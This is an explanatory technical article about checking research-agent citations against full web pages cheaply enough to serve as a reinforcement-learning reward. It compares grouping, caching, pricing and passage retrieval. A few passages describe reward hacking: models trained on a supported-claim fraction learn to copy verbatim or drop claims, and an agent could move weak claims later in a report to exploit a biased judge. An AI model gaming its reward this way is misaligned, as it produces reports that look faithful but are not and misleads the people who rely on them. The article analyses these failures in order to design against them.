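# Checking claims against full web pages at a cost reinforcement learning can bear

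## The checking task and what one report costs

A research agent is a program that uses a large language model to answer a question by searching the web, opening pages and writing a report with citations. Companies sell such agents under names like "deep research". A cited page may contain something different from the claim it is cited for, or nothing relevant to it, so citations can make a report look more dependable than it is.

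Developers can use reinforcement learning to train an agent to be more faithful to the pages it cites. The model produces trial outputs, a program gives each one a score (the reward), and an update to the model makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, describes how this training can cover the whole process, from planning to the final answer. To reward faithfulness, a program must compare the statements in every trial report with the pages that the report cites. The pages are long and mostly irrelevant to any one statement, a report can contain hundreds of statements, and training uses thousands of trial reports. The comparison must use little enough compute to run throughout training and be accurate enough that the agent learns to be faithful.

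### From question to cited report

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical agent, which repeats a cycle of thinking, calling a tool and receiving the result. A search tool returns titles, addresses and snippets, an open tool returns the first 10,000 characters of a page, and a find tool returns the text around a keyword. The agent then writes its answer, with an explanation and citations. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), a second language model condenses each page the agent visits into at most 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or word fragment, about four characters of English), and the agent writes its report from those summaries.

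Because the agent has often worked from less than the full page, a designer must choose what to check the report against. Zhang and colleagues give their checking model the material that the agent received from the cited addresses, and they count at most 20 addresses so that the agent cannot earn reward by citing everything. This keeps the input short, but if an agent reads summaries, an error in a summary would pass into the report and the check would not catch it. A reader who follows the citation gets the full page, so "source page" here means the full text of the page or document that the agent fetched and the report cites.

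Users of commercial fetch tools may not know how much of a page reached the model. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) compared several providers' tools on pages of increasing size. Only Anthropic's reported input token count grew with page size, reaching about 760,000 tokens for a 2 MB page.

### Rewards within a group

Many developers train such agents with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each question the current model writes several complete reports. Each of these is a rollout. The algorithm scores them all and uses the group's average score as the baseline. In the form that *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) gives, the advantage of rollout i is

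A_i = (R_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

where R_i is the reward of that rollout, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. A positive value makes the model more likely to write those tokens again, and a negative value makes it less likely.

Suppose four reports on one question receive rewards of 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.70. The mean is 0.80, the standard deviation is about 0.07, and the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Rewards of 0.50, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.30 would give the same advantages. Only differences within the group provide a training signal, so the checking has to cover every report in the group. Zhang and colleagues use eight rollouts per question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which trains models to write accurate long answers, uses four.

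The plainest reward for faithfulness is a fraction:

R = supported claims / all claims in the report

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) includes a baseline that uses the fraction of a report's claims supported by the sources as the reward. For example, a report with 80 claims earns 0.90 if the sources support 72 of them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* uses the same fraction but counts sentences instead of claims.

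A model can raise this fraction without becoming more useful by writing less and keeping only the safest claims, which is why the baseline in *Only Say What You Know* adds terms for detail and relevance. *Copying Is Not Grounding* found that training on the share of supported sentences also leads models into shortcuts, including verbatim copying. Better checking will not prevent copying, because even a perfect checker would approve every copied sentence, so other parts of the reward have to discourage it.

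### Claims and verifiers

A claim is one checkable statement taken from a report. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a method for scoring the accuracy of long answers, checks only claims that evidence could plausibly prove true or false. Each claim should describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it, as in "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California." This definition excludes opinions, advice and hypotheticals.

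A research report can contain hundreds of claims. In *DEER*, a benchmark for research agents, Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) had annotators split two reports into claims, and they found 728. Some of these need no outside evidence, such as recaps of the report's own content. Across the reports that Han and colleagues evaluated, only 62.5% of the claims that did need evidence had their own citation. The rest relied on a citation elsewhere in the text. Extracting claims and matching them to pages therefore introduces its own errors, but the costs below exclude that step and start from a list in which each claim already has its page.

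A verifier decides whether a source page supports a claim. It can be a simple rule, a small model trained for the purpose, or a large general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge. It makes a false acceptance when it labels an unsupported claim as supported, and a false rejection when it labels a supported claim as unsupported.

A claim should be marked "unsupported" if the cited page does not contain it, even if the claim is true. Han and colleagues apply a strict standard that requires the document to clearly and directly include the claim's core facts, such as its figures and causal direction. Two annotators independently judged 100 claims and reached good agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They still disagreed on some claims, so a verifier's measured accuracy depends a little on whose labels are used to score it.

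### What a fetched page contains

When a program fetches a web page as text, the menus may come before the article. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, reproduces the start of a fetched Wikipedia page on Da Hong Pao, a Chinese tea. Interface text such as "Jump to content" and "Main page" appears between the title and the article.

A web page's measured length depends heavily on how it is cleaned. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction*, cite the HTTP Archive, a project that tracks the size of web pages. In August 2025 the median page had 869.8 KB of source code, or about 223,000 tokens. Scripts and styling made up about 96% of it, leaving about 9,000 tokens. Having a judge read the full source would be too expensive, but a minority of pages keep their real text inside the scripts, so a cleaner that deletes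 scripts also deletes the evidence on those pages.

Even after a page is cleaned, most of its text is irrelevant to any single question. *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) ran 100 real queries and fetched the top five results for each. At the median, a program had to process 761 KB of HTML to get the 7.1 KB of passages that the model used, a ratio of 107 to 1. Fetching was also unreliable. At least 39% of the 500 addresses returned less than half their text when the program did not run the page's JavaScript, and about 19% blocked automated visitors.

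A verifier that checks against an incomplete copy of a page will reject sound claims whose supporting sentences are missing. Han and colleagues use a separate "error" label for paywalls, captchas and server failures, so that an unreadable page does not count as a verdict on the claim. A simpler precaution during training is to save the text when the agent fetches it and check claims against that copy, because a second fetch may return something different.

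When software flattens a table into plain text, a figure can end up many lines from its column heading, and any cut between the two leaves a number with no label. PDFs can also be very long. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal, 2024) describes a fact-checking system built on stored web documents. The median document had only 28 sentences, but some ran to hundreds of thousands of characters. These were typically PDFs of legislation, documentation or transcripts, which a human fact-checker would scroll through. The system's embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that software can compare passages by meaning, accepted only 512 tokens at a time, so it could cover almost none of a document that long. Ullrich and colleagues therefore cut documents into chunks, contiguous pieces of at most 2,048 characters, and searched those.

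### One claim at a time

The most literal way to check a text is to give every claim its own call to the verifier. VeriScore does this, on answers far shorter than a research report. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, counted the work for an average answer of 14 sentences:

1. An extraction model takes each sentence in turn, with the full answer as context, and lists its claims. That makes 14 calls, which yield 23 claims.
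2. Each claim becomes a Google query, for 23 searches.
3. A verification model judges each claim against its search results, for another 23 calls.

Checking one answer takes 60 calls and about 100 seconds in total. When Rajendhran and colleagues timed the pipeline on 200 examples, searching took an average of 21.4 seconds and running the models took 83.0.

When the agent has already fetched the pages, a checker can skip step 2, in which VeriScore searches for evidence, and save about a fifth of the time. But full pages give it much more to read than search results do. Search results are snippets, and in the data of Rajendhran and colleagues, the combined evidence for an entire answer averaged about 4,000 tokens, less than half the length of one median web page.

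The pipeline needs a lot of compute even with snippets. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used VeriScore as a live reward and dedicated 32 H100 GPUs (Nvidia data-centre chips) to claim extraction and verification, as many as it assigned to training workers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this by dropping retrieval from training. It scores claims with a factual checklist and a truthfulness model, both prepared in advance and anchored to the base model's existing knowledge. This is sensible if the aim is general accuracy, but it doesn't work for faithfulness to sources because the reward doesn't depend on the page.

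### Counting page tokens

When a verifier reads whole pages, nearly all of its input is page text, so the number of page tokens gives a fair first estimate of cost. Suppose a report makes n claims, each citing one of m pages, and each page is L tokens long. If each call contains one claim and its whole page, the verifier reads nL page tokens. If one call covers all the claims that cite a page, the verifier reads each page once, for a total of mL. With passage retrieval, software ranks the chunks of the cited page by relevance to the claim and gives the verifier only the top k. If each chunk is s tokens long, the verifier reads nks page tokens.

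The table shows this calculation for 80 claims citing 20 pages of 12,000 tokens each, with two 1,000-token chunks per claim. The last column multiplies the result by eight, the GRPO group size.

| What the verifier reads | Page tokens | One report | Eight rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole page, once per claim | nL | 960,000 | 7,680,000 |
| The whole page, once for all its claims | mL | 240,000 | 1,920,000 |
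| Selected chunks, per claim | nks | 160,000 | 1,280,000 |

The example has fewer claims than the 728 that Han and colleagues counted in two reports, and its pages are somewhat longer than the HTTP Archive median.

Most of the saving in tokens comes from grouping the claims by page, so that each page is read only once. This divides the token count by n/m, the number of claims per page, which is four here. Grouping saves nothing in a report that cites each page only once. Reading chunks instead of whole pages cuts the remaining tokens by a third, but that saving is easily lost. Chunks use fewer tokens only when the number of claims per page times ks is less than L. In the example, that product is 4 × 2,000 = 8,000 tokens. If pages were 9,000 tokens long, the two methods would use nearly the same number of tokens, 180,000 for whole pages and 160,000 for chunks. If they were under 8,000, reading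 whole pages would use fewer.

Retrieving smaller chunks saves more tokens compared with reading full pages. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested a VeriScore reward that retrieves four chunks of 256 tokens per claim, which would reduce the total for the 80 claims to about 82,000 tokens. The savings also grow when documents are long. If one of the 20 pages were a PDF of 400,000 characters, about 100,000 tokens, and four claims still cited it, checking one claim at a time would take 1,312,000 tokens and reading each page once would take 328,000, while the larger chunks would still total 160,000. A few such PDFs in a training set can determine which method fits the compute budget.

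The cost model leaves out the verdicts and the instructions repeated in every call, which don't affect both methods equally. If the instructions take 500 tokens, 80 separate calls add 40,000 tokens to the chunk method's 160,000, while 20 calls, one per page, add only 10,000. This shrinks the gap between the two methods from 80,000 tokens to 50,000. A model that reasons before giving its verdict can also write several hundred tokens per claim. Providers usually charge more for output than for input, so on short chunks the reasoning may cost more than the reading.

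Selecting parts of a page can also use more tokens than it saves. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* tested a version of Anthropic's fetch tool that writes code to filter a page before the model reads it. On 8 KB pages, the reported input token count was roughly 8 to 22 times that of the basic version. Those pages were short, and the test did not include pages full of irrelevant text, where a filter has the most to remove.

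To retrieve passages by embeddings, the embedding model must first process every chunk of every page. In the example, it would process the same 240,000 tokens that a judge would read in whole pages, but it is a much smaller model. Ullrich and colleagues first used BM25, a keyword-matching formula that needs no neural network, to narrow each claim's store to at most 6,000 chunks. Embedding the remaining chunks still took an average of 40 seconds per claim on one Tesla V100, an older GPU. Their stores held about 1,000 documents per claim, so a report with 20 pages would need far less embedding, and the agent's own pages need embedding only once, however many claims cite them.

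## Reading the whole page once for many claims

In grouped verification, a judge reads each page once instead of once per claim. The judge receives the full text of the page and every claim that cites it, then returns one verdict per claim.

### What the full page preserves

Suppose an agent reads a page about a drug trial and writes in its report that "the drug cuts hospital admissions by 30%". One sentence in the page's results section gives that figure. But the trial was limited to patients over 65, a detail in the methods section several thousand tokens earlier, and the effect disappeared after a year, which is mentioned only near the end. A judge that sees only the results sentence will probably accept the claim. Giving it the full page provides the details it needs to reject the claim, though it may still miss them.

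In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied errors of this kind in research reports. The typical errors they list, drawn from a pilot study of real model failures, include neglected qualifiers, reversed cause and effect, and separate facts merged into one misleading claim. A verifier can catch a merged claim only if it sees both passages the facts came from. Huang and colleagues argue that checkers built to match simple facts against short snippets may not suit reports that require reasoning over full documents. Their own checking agent summarises each document it finds, then runs follow-up questions against the document to recover details the summary left out. The agent searches the wider literature to decide whether a claim is true, rather than checking the claim against a cited page, but in both tasks a shortened source can omit the decisive detail.

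The full page matters most when the verdict is "unsupported". A single sentence can be enough to show that a page supports a claim, but showing that it doesn't requires checking the whole page. If a retrieval step selects two chunks out of twelve and misses the one with the evidence, even a good judge will reject a supported claim. Giving the judge the whole page removes this source of error, though fetching and cleaning can still lose text and the judge can still misread the rest.

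### From a list of claims to a list of verdicts

Han and colleagues group claims by the address of the page they cite. A working version of the procedure looks like this:

1. Map each claim to its page or pages. If a claim has no citation of its own, a language model finds the earlier sentence it depends on, and the claim inherits that sentence's citation.
2. Collect the claims for each page. A claim that cites two pages joins both groups.
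3. Split any group that exceeds a fixed cap, such as 10 or 20 claims.
4. Send one prompt per group, containing the instructions, the page and the numbered claims.
5. Parse the reply into one verdict per claim number.
6. Ask again about any claim whose verdict is missing, duplicated or unreadable.

Han and colleagues illustrate the inheritance in step 1 with a report on solar cells. One sentence cites a source for laboratory efficiencies above 45%. The next attributes the increase to layers of different semiconductor materials but has no citation, so it inherits the first sentence's source. Among claims that needed outside evidence, inheritance raised the share that their system could check from 62.5% to about 91%.

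About 71% of the inherited citations that the model selected were correct. Han and colleagues point out that a wrong page can't make a claim count as supported unless the page supports it. But if the right page is missing from the list, the judge will reject a claim that the agent's sources do support. Taking every citation within a window of nearby sentences finds more of the right pages, up to 93%, but it also adds many irrelevant pages that have to be read.

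Claims that rest on two pages are harder to group. If one page gives a company's revenue for 2024 and another gives it for 2025, neither page alone supports a claim that revenue doubled. The program needs a separate call with both pages for such claims, or it will count them as unsupported.

Steps 5 and 6 guard against matching verdicts to the wrong claims, a failure that doesn't occur when each call checks a single claim. If the judge skips claim 7 and the program matches verdicts to claims by position, claim 7 gets the verdict for claim 8, and the verdicts after it are shifted too. Requiring the claim number beside each verdict lets the program detect the missing one. Asking the judge to repeat the first few words of the claim also catches a verdict attached to the wrong number. The program can then resend only the affected claims. If a retry fails too, it should record an error and leave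 the claim out of the reward, because a formatting failure by the judge isn't evidence that the agent wrote something unfaithful.

### How the cap changes the cost

If each call can check at most g claims, a page with c claims needs c/g calls, rounded up, and each call reads the full page. Raising the cap therefore saves tokens only on pages with more claims than the old cap.

A report usually cites some pages more often than others. Suppose that, of the 20 pages in the example, two are cited for 20 claims each, four for five, six for two and eight for one. There are still 80 claims, and the pages are still 12,000 tokens long.

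| Cap on claims per call | Calls | Page tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 960,000 |
| 2 | 46 | 552,000 |
| 5 | 26 | 312,000 |
| 10 | 22 | 264,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 240,000 |

A cap of five already captures 90% of the possible saving. Going from 10 to 20 affects only the two most-cited pages.

Han and colleagues found a similar flattening in dollar costs. With GPT-5-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model, as the judge, checking 1,000 claims one at a time cost $12.84. Checking them in groups of up to ten cut this to $3.65, and groups of up to twenty cut it to $3.46. If every group had been full, the first two prices would imply that about $10.21 of the $12.84 went to costs incurred once per call, mainly reading the page, and $2.63 to costs incurred for each claim regardless of group size. Groups of twenty would then have cost $3.14. The actual saving was smaller, probably because many pages had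 too few claims to fill a larger group. On this estimate, no group size could bring the price below $2.63, because each claim still needs its own text in the prompt and its own verdict in the reply.

A large cap also makes each call slower, because the judge writes its verdicts one after another. Twenty verdicts with 100 tokens of explanation each take 2,000 tokens in sequence, while two groups of ten can run in parallel. When a page has only a few more claims than the cap, splitting them evenly into two groups uses the same number of page tokens as filling one group and putting the rest in a second, and it finishes sooner.

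### Reusing the computation for a page

Prefix caching makes it cheaper to read the same page in several calls. A language model computes intermediate values for each token, called key-value states, and uses them when processing later tokens. OpenAI and other providers can store these states for the beginning of a prompt. If a later prompt starts with exactly the same text, the model reuses the stored states and processes only what follows.

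The page has to come before the claim in the prompt so that the model can process the page once and reuse the result for every claim. The model works from left to right, and the state for each token depends on all the tokens before it. When the order is instructions, page, claim, all calls about one page are identical up to the claim, so they share the same states up to that point. Putting the claim before the page would change the states for the page text, and the model would have to process the page again for each claim.

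A program may also have to mark where the shared text ends. By default, recent OpenAI models store the prompt up to the end of the latest message. If that message contains the claim, the next call, with a different claim, won't match the stored text. Placing an explicit marker (a "cache breakpoint") directly after the page avoids this. These models also require at least 1,024 tokens of shared text, which excludes very short pages.

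Providers charge extra to store a prefix and much less to reuse it. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store one for at least 30 minutes. Reusing it costs 0.1 times the normal price on most of its recent models and 0.05 times on the newest. For a page of L tokens with c claims, checked in separate calls, the page tokens cost the equivalent of

L × [w + (c − 1) × r]

tokens at the normal price, where w is the storage multiplier and r the reuse multiplier. At 1.25 and 0.1, ten calls cost 2.15 times one ordinary reading of the page, compared with 10 times without caching. At 0.05 they cost 1.70 times.

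In the uneven example, 80 separate calls at the 0.05 rate cost the equivalent of 312,000 page tokens, with no caching for the eight pages that have only one claim. That is the same as grouping with a cap of five and 30% more than grouping with a cap of 20. At the 0.1 rate, the calls cost the equivalent of 348,000 page tokens. Separate calls are therefore nearly as cheap as grouping when reuse is heavily discounted and few pages have many claims. They were a much weaker substitute when OpenAI introduced prompt caching, because reused tokens then cost half the normal price (*Prompt Caching in the API*, 2024).

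Badly timed calls can wipe out the saving. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a stored prefix becomes available only after the first response begins. A training program that sends all the calls for a page at once will reuse nothing, and it may pay the higher storage price on every call. It should send one call, wait for the response to start, and then send the rest. Anthropic keeps a prefix for five minutes by default and renews that period at no charge with each use. OpenAI stores prefixes on individual machines, and above about 15 requests per minute it may send some requests to a machine that lacks the prefix. Caching can also cut the wait for the first token of a response by up to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*.

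Grouping and caching can work together. The rollouts in a GRPO group answer the same question, so they may cite some of the same pages. If all eight rollouts cite one page, the eight grouped calls cost as much as eight full readings of it without caching, or 1.6 with caching at the 0.05 rate. Caching requires the page's text to be identical in all eight calls, so the program should store one copy per page rather than one per rollout. If a timestamp or advertisement near the top differs between copies, nothing after it can be reused.

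### List prices and discounts for waiting

The prices below are in dollars per million tokens and come from late-2026 lists: Anthropic's *Pricing* for the Claude models, OpenAI for GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's *Pricing* for the older GPT-5-mini. Storage prices are for the shortest lifetime available. The last column is the cost of reading the example report's 240,000 page tokens once, before any caching.

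| Model | Input | Output | Store prefix | Reuse prefix | Pages of one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $10.00 | $0.40 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $5.00 | $0.20 | $0.96 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | $0.25 | $2.00 | none listed | $0.025 | $0.06 |
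| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.024 |

The choice of judge changes the cost of reading by a factor of 80, far more than any choice of cap. Once the judge reads each page only once, its output also becomes a large part of the total cost. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 500 tokens of reasoning for each of the 80 claims would cost $0.40, nearly as much as reading all the pages, while 100 tokens per claim would cost $0.08.

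Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and the higher price applies to the entire prompt, including any reused part. Anthropic estimates that a 500 kB research paper in PDF form has about 125,000 tokens. Reading it in one call with Haiku would cost about 6 cents, while two calls with half the paper each would cost just over 1 cent. But a claim may depend on both halves, which is the problem that reading full pages was meant to solve. The per-token price of Anthropic's other current models stays the same for prompts of up to a million tokens.

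Providers also sell cheaper processing to customers who can wait. They call this "batch" processing, but it differs from grouping, which puts several claims into one prompt. A batch interface accepts a file of prompts, each with one or more claims, and returns the answers later. OpenAI's *Batch API* halves the price and returns results within 24 hours, often sooner. It cancels any requests that are unfinished at the deadline. A batch can hold up to 50,000 requests, and each needs its own identifier because the answers may come back in a different order. Anthropic gives the same discount, which applies on top of the caching discount.

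This delay rules out batch processing for most rewards, because each update to the model has to wait for the scores. If each of 300 updates waited a full day, the run would take 300 days. OpenAI also offers 30% off some models for answers within two hours, and 40% off for answers within eight. Even a two-hour wait per update could add 25 days to the run while expensive training hardware sits idle. Batch prices make more sense for work outside the training loop, such as measuring a judge's accuracy before training begins, auditing saved reports, or labelling examples to train a smaller checker.

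### How well judges use long inputs

A judge may overlook part of a page even when the whole page is in the prompt. The best-known evidence is the "lost in the middle" effect, described by Liu and colleagues in 2023, in which models used information near the beginning or end of a long input more reliably than information in the middle. The models they tested are several generations older than the ones in the price table, so their results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a current judge, which would need its own test.

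Han and colleagues had this effect in mind when they designed the step that extracts claims from a report. Each call includes the full report but asks the model to extract claims from only a limited number of its sentences. When they doubled that number from 10 to 20, the share of human-annotated claims that the model found fell from 96.3% to 92.7% for GPT-5.2 and from 92.2% to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. The report in the prompt was the same in both settings, so the loss came from asking for more work per call. The annotations cover only two reports. Omissions are also easier to catch in verification than in extraction, because a program can check the verdicts against the list of claims it sent but can't detect a claim that the model never extracted.

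Verification also requires more than finding matching words. In an example from Han and colleagues, the claim gives efficiencies "above 45%" and the source reports 46.2%. The judge has to find the figure, recognise that it describes the same kind of cell under laboratory conditions, and compare two numbers that don't match as text. A model that can find a copied sentence anywhere in a long document may still fail at this, so simple retrieval tests overstate how well it would check claims.

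In Han and colleagues' tests, the judge was more accurate with full pages than with selected chunks, although they warn that irrelevant text in long documents can cause errors. The comparison averages over many pages, so it could hide a weakness on the longest ones. A developer can check for this by taking claims with known support, moving the supporting passage to different positions in a long page, and recording how often the verdict changes. The same test should also move qualifiers. A judge that overlooks the supporting passage rejects a sound claim, while one that overlooks a distant qualifier accepts an overstated claim and so rewards the agent for leaving qualifiers out.

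### Whether one verdict affects the next

In a grouped call, the judge can see its earlier verdicts when it writes the next one. This could help with related claims, since working out what a table measures for one claim also helps with the others. Huang and colleagues use this overlap in a cheaper version of their agent, which checks claims with related meanings together, and report little loss of accuracy. But a long run of "supported" verdicts could make another "supported" more likely, whatever the page contains.

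Accuracy did not fall as Han and colleagues made their groups larger, which is some evidence against a strong harmful effect. But if nearly all the claims are sound, average accuracy can hide a growing tendency to answer "supported". Of the 100 claims their annotators labelled, 82 were supported and 5 were unsupported, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored well. Han and colleagues recognised this imbalance and added false claims, which they created by changing numbers or reversing meanings. Even with a balanced set, comparing group sizes doesn't isolate how one verdict influences another, because a larger group also gives the judge more to do.

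Shuffling the claims is a more direct test. The developer runs the same group several times in one order and several times in different orders. Some verdicts will change even when the order stays fixed, because the model's output varies between identical requests. If more verdicts change when the order changes, a claim's position in the list or the verdicts before it are affecting the result.

An order effect would matter more in training than in a one-off evaluation. If the program always lists claims in the order they appear in the report, the same bias affects the later claims in every rollout, and the agent could gain reward by moving its weakest claims later in the report. Randomising the order in each call turns that bias into noise. Pooling the claims of all eight rollouts into one call would save more reading, but then the verdicts on one report could influence the score of another,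 and GRPO learns from the differences between those scores. Separate calls with a cached page remove that influence, for about 30% more in page tokens than the cheapest grouping in the example.

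## Checking each claim against retrieved passages

Passage retrieval gives the judge only the chunks of a page that seem most relevant to a claim. The judge then has less irrelevant text to misread, and the amount it reads no longer depends on the length of the page.

### From a page to two passages

Suppose an agent fetches the annual review of Norvik Ferries, an invented company, and writes in its report: "Norvik Ferries carried 2.4 million passengers in 2024, 12% more than in 2023." Under the heading "Results for 2024", the page reads: "The company had a strong year. It transported 2.4 million people, up from 2.14 million the year before." That is a rise of 12%, so the page supports the claim.

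The program first removes the page's menus, cookie notice and footer, which leaves 12,000 tokens. It should keep the headings, because here the heading is the only text near the figures that gives the year.

Next the program splits the page into chunks. Cutting every 1,000 tokens gives 12 chunks, but one cut leaves the heading "Results for 2024" at the end of chunk 6 and its figures at the start of chunk 7, with neither the year nor the company's name. *SEEK* (2026), a study of multilingual fact-checking, points out that fixed cuts can separate decisive information from its context. Building chunks from whole sentences prevents cuts in mid-sentence but could still leave the heading in chunk 6. With overlap, each chunk also repeats the last 100 tokens of the one before, so chunk 7 includes the heading and the index grows by about 9%. The program could instead attach the neighbouring chunks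 when it shows chunk 7 to the judge. The judge would then see the heading, but the search would still have to find chunk 7 without it.

The program now scores every chunk against the claim. BM25 does this by counting shared words:

score = Σ IDF(w) × f(w) × (a + 1) / [f(w) + a × (1 − b + b × length / average length)]

The sum is over the words w in the claim. Here f(w) is the number of times w occurs in the chunk, and IDF(w) is larger for words that occur in fewer chunks. The constant a, often about 1.2, limits the benefit of repeating a word, and b, often about 0.75, corrects for long chunks. A match on "12%", which is rare on this page, raises the score much more than a match on "Norvik", which occurs throughout it.

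Dense retrieval instead ranks the chunks by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction as the claim's. To combine the two rankings, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, use reciprocal-rank fusion. In its common form, a chunk earns 1/(60 + r) for being ranked r-th in a list, and the program adds up what it earns from both lists. With invented ranks, the four best chunks look like this:

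| Chunk | Content | BM25 rank | Embedding rank | Fused score | Rank after reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "Norvik Ferries passengers paid 12% more in 2024 than in 2023" | 1 | 3 | 0.03227 | 3 |
| 7 | The passenger totals | 4 | 1 | 0.03202 | 1 |
| 4 | A note that totals from 2024 include a newly bought route | 2 | 4 | 0.03175 | 2 |
| 3 | Visitor numbers for the region | 5 | 2 | 0.03151 | 4 |

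Chunk 2 ranks first because it contains nearly every word of the claim, even though it is about fares. A reranker can correct this. It is usually a cross-encoder, a small model that reads the claim and a chunk together and scores how well they match. It must run once for every pair, so the program applies it only to the top candidates. With 80 claims and 12 chunks per page, reranking four candidates per claim takes 320 runs, instead of the 960 needed to rerank every chunk.

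If k is 2, the judge receives chunks 7 and 4. The program puts them back in page order, 4 before 7, and marks the gap between them, so that phrases like "the year before" or "as noted above" still make sense. Together, the chunks contain both the passenger totals and the change in how the company counts passengers.

The order of the passages may also affect the verdict directly. Pavlíček and colleagues compared two set-ups that gave the judge the same passages for 99 of 100 real-world claims, but in a different order for 31. Accuracy was 65% with one set-up and 61% with the other. Some of that gap may be chance, because their judge changed some verdicts when it received the same input twice.

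### What the scores miss

BM25 misses paraphrases, such as "transported" and "people" on the page for "carried" and "passengers" in the claim. It also misses numbers written in another format, such as 2,400,000 for 2.4 million, and numbers that the reader has to calculate. The supporting passage doesn't contain the claim's 12% figure, but the passage about fares does, so BM25 may favor the wrong passage.

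Embeddings handle paraphrase better but capture exact details poorly. A sentence about 2.4 million passengers in 2024 may get almost the same embedding as one about 2.1 million in 2022, which is a serious weakness when the claim depends on the figure. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) notes that embedding models trained on general text can also do poorly in specialised fields such as science. Many systems therefore use both methods. In *TRUST Agents* (2026), for example, BM25 contributes 60% of a passage's score and embeddings 40%.

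Pronouns make passages harder to retrieve. If a passage calls a company "it", BM25 has no name to match and the embedding carries less information about the subject. *FIZZ* (2024), a method for checking summaries, replaces pronouns with the names they refer to before splitting the document. Putting the page title and section heading at the top of every chunk also helps and takes less compute.

Qualifiers are harder to retrieve, because these methods all rank chunks by how well they match the claim, and a sentence that limits a claim may have little in common with it. In the earlier drug-trial example, a sentence giving the age limit might share no content words with the claim about hospital admissions, so a retriever could easily miss it.

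### Documents too long to embed

Ullrich and colleagues first tried embedding whole documents for their fact-checking system, but the longest ones far exceeded the embedding model's input limit, so a relevant clause on page 80 of a legal PDF could not affect the search.

Each chunk holds as many whole sentences as fit in 2,048 characters, which fills the embedding model's input at about four characters per token. The full text of the previous and next chunks is stored with it. The embedding covers only the chunk itself, because small units make the search more precise. The large model that writes the verdict also gets the neighbouring chunks, so it can read the passage in context.

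To avoid selecting ten versions of the same passage, the system uses maximal marginal relevance. It takes the 40 chunks most similar to the claim and picks ten, one at a time, by the highest value of

0.75 × similarity to the claim − 0.25 × highest similarity to any chunk already picked

Suppose a page gives a figure in its summary and repeats it in the body. Once the summary is picked, the repetition scores 0.33, because its similarity is 0.76 to the claim but 0.95 to the summary. A note on how the figure was calculated has a similarity of 0.70 to the claim and only 0.40 to the summary, so it scores 0.43 and is picked next. This scoring is one way to make room for qualifiers when the passages come from a single web page.

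The system came third in the 2024 AVeriTeC shared task, a competition in checking real-world claims. It gave both the right label and adequate evidence for 50.4% of the test claims, compared with 11% for the organisers' baseline. Ullrich and colleagues did not vary the retriever, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from chunking and how much from using GPT-4o as the judge.

Its settings also don't transfer directly to a page that the agent has already cited. Ten chunks with two neighbours each can total up to 61,000 characters, or about 15,000 tokens per claim. This is a small fraction of the thousand documents the system searches, but more than the entire 12,000-token page in the example. A checker for cited pages needs fewer chunks or shorter neighbours to use fewer tokens than reading the whole page.

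*Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) also supports splitting long documents. It tested retrieval of documents that contain one planted fact. For documents above about 4,000 tokens, using a single embedding per document ranked the right one first 30% of the time, compared with 86% for chunks of 1,024 tokens. For shorter documents, the single embedding did slightly better, at 99% against 96%. Chunks of 128 tokens did worse than the single embedding at both lengths.

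### Why search snippets are not enough

The easiest passages to get are the snippets a search engine returns with its results. VeriScore and several similar methods use them as their only evidence. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that snippets averaged 23.75 words and often broke off mid-sentence, while the pages they came from averaged 7,054 words.

Their alternative fetches the full pages, cuts them into overlapping chunks, and uses BM25 to select the ones most relevant to each claim. Their example is the claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. The snippets contained growth figures for scattered periods, and VeriScore returned "not enough evidence". One of the full pages had a table showing that yearly sales rose from 297 million units in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015, and with it the verifier correctly rejected the claim.

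The verifier reached the right verdict, but its reasoning was weak. It calculated growth for each year, from 59% down to 14%, and rejected the claim because growth wasn't a steady 27%. The claim more naturally refers to an average, and the average compound rate is about 37%, so the claim is still false. If the average had been 27%, the verifier would have rejected a true claim by the same reasoning. The retrieved evidence was also repetitive. Eight of the ten passages came from one page, and only one contained the table.

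Across 400 annotated answers, the scores from *FaStfact* were closer to human scores than those of the four other methods tested. The average score was 0.792 from the human annotations, 0.780 from *FaStfact* and 0.899 from VeriScore. *FaStfact* used 5,615 tokens per answer, against 22,848 for VeriScore. But it also extracts claims differently and skips the evidence search for any claim the model is confident about, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of full pages. The only direct comparison of pages with snippets is the smartphone example.

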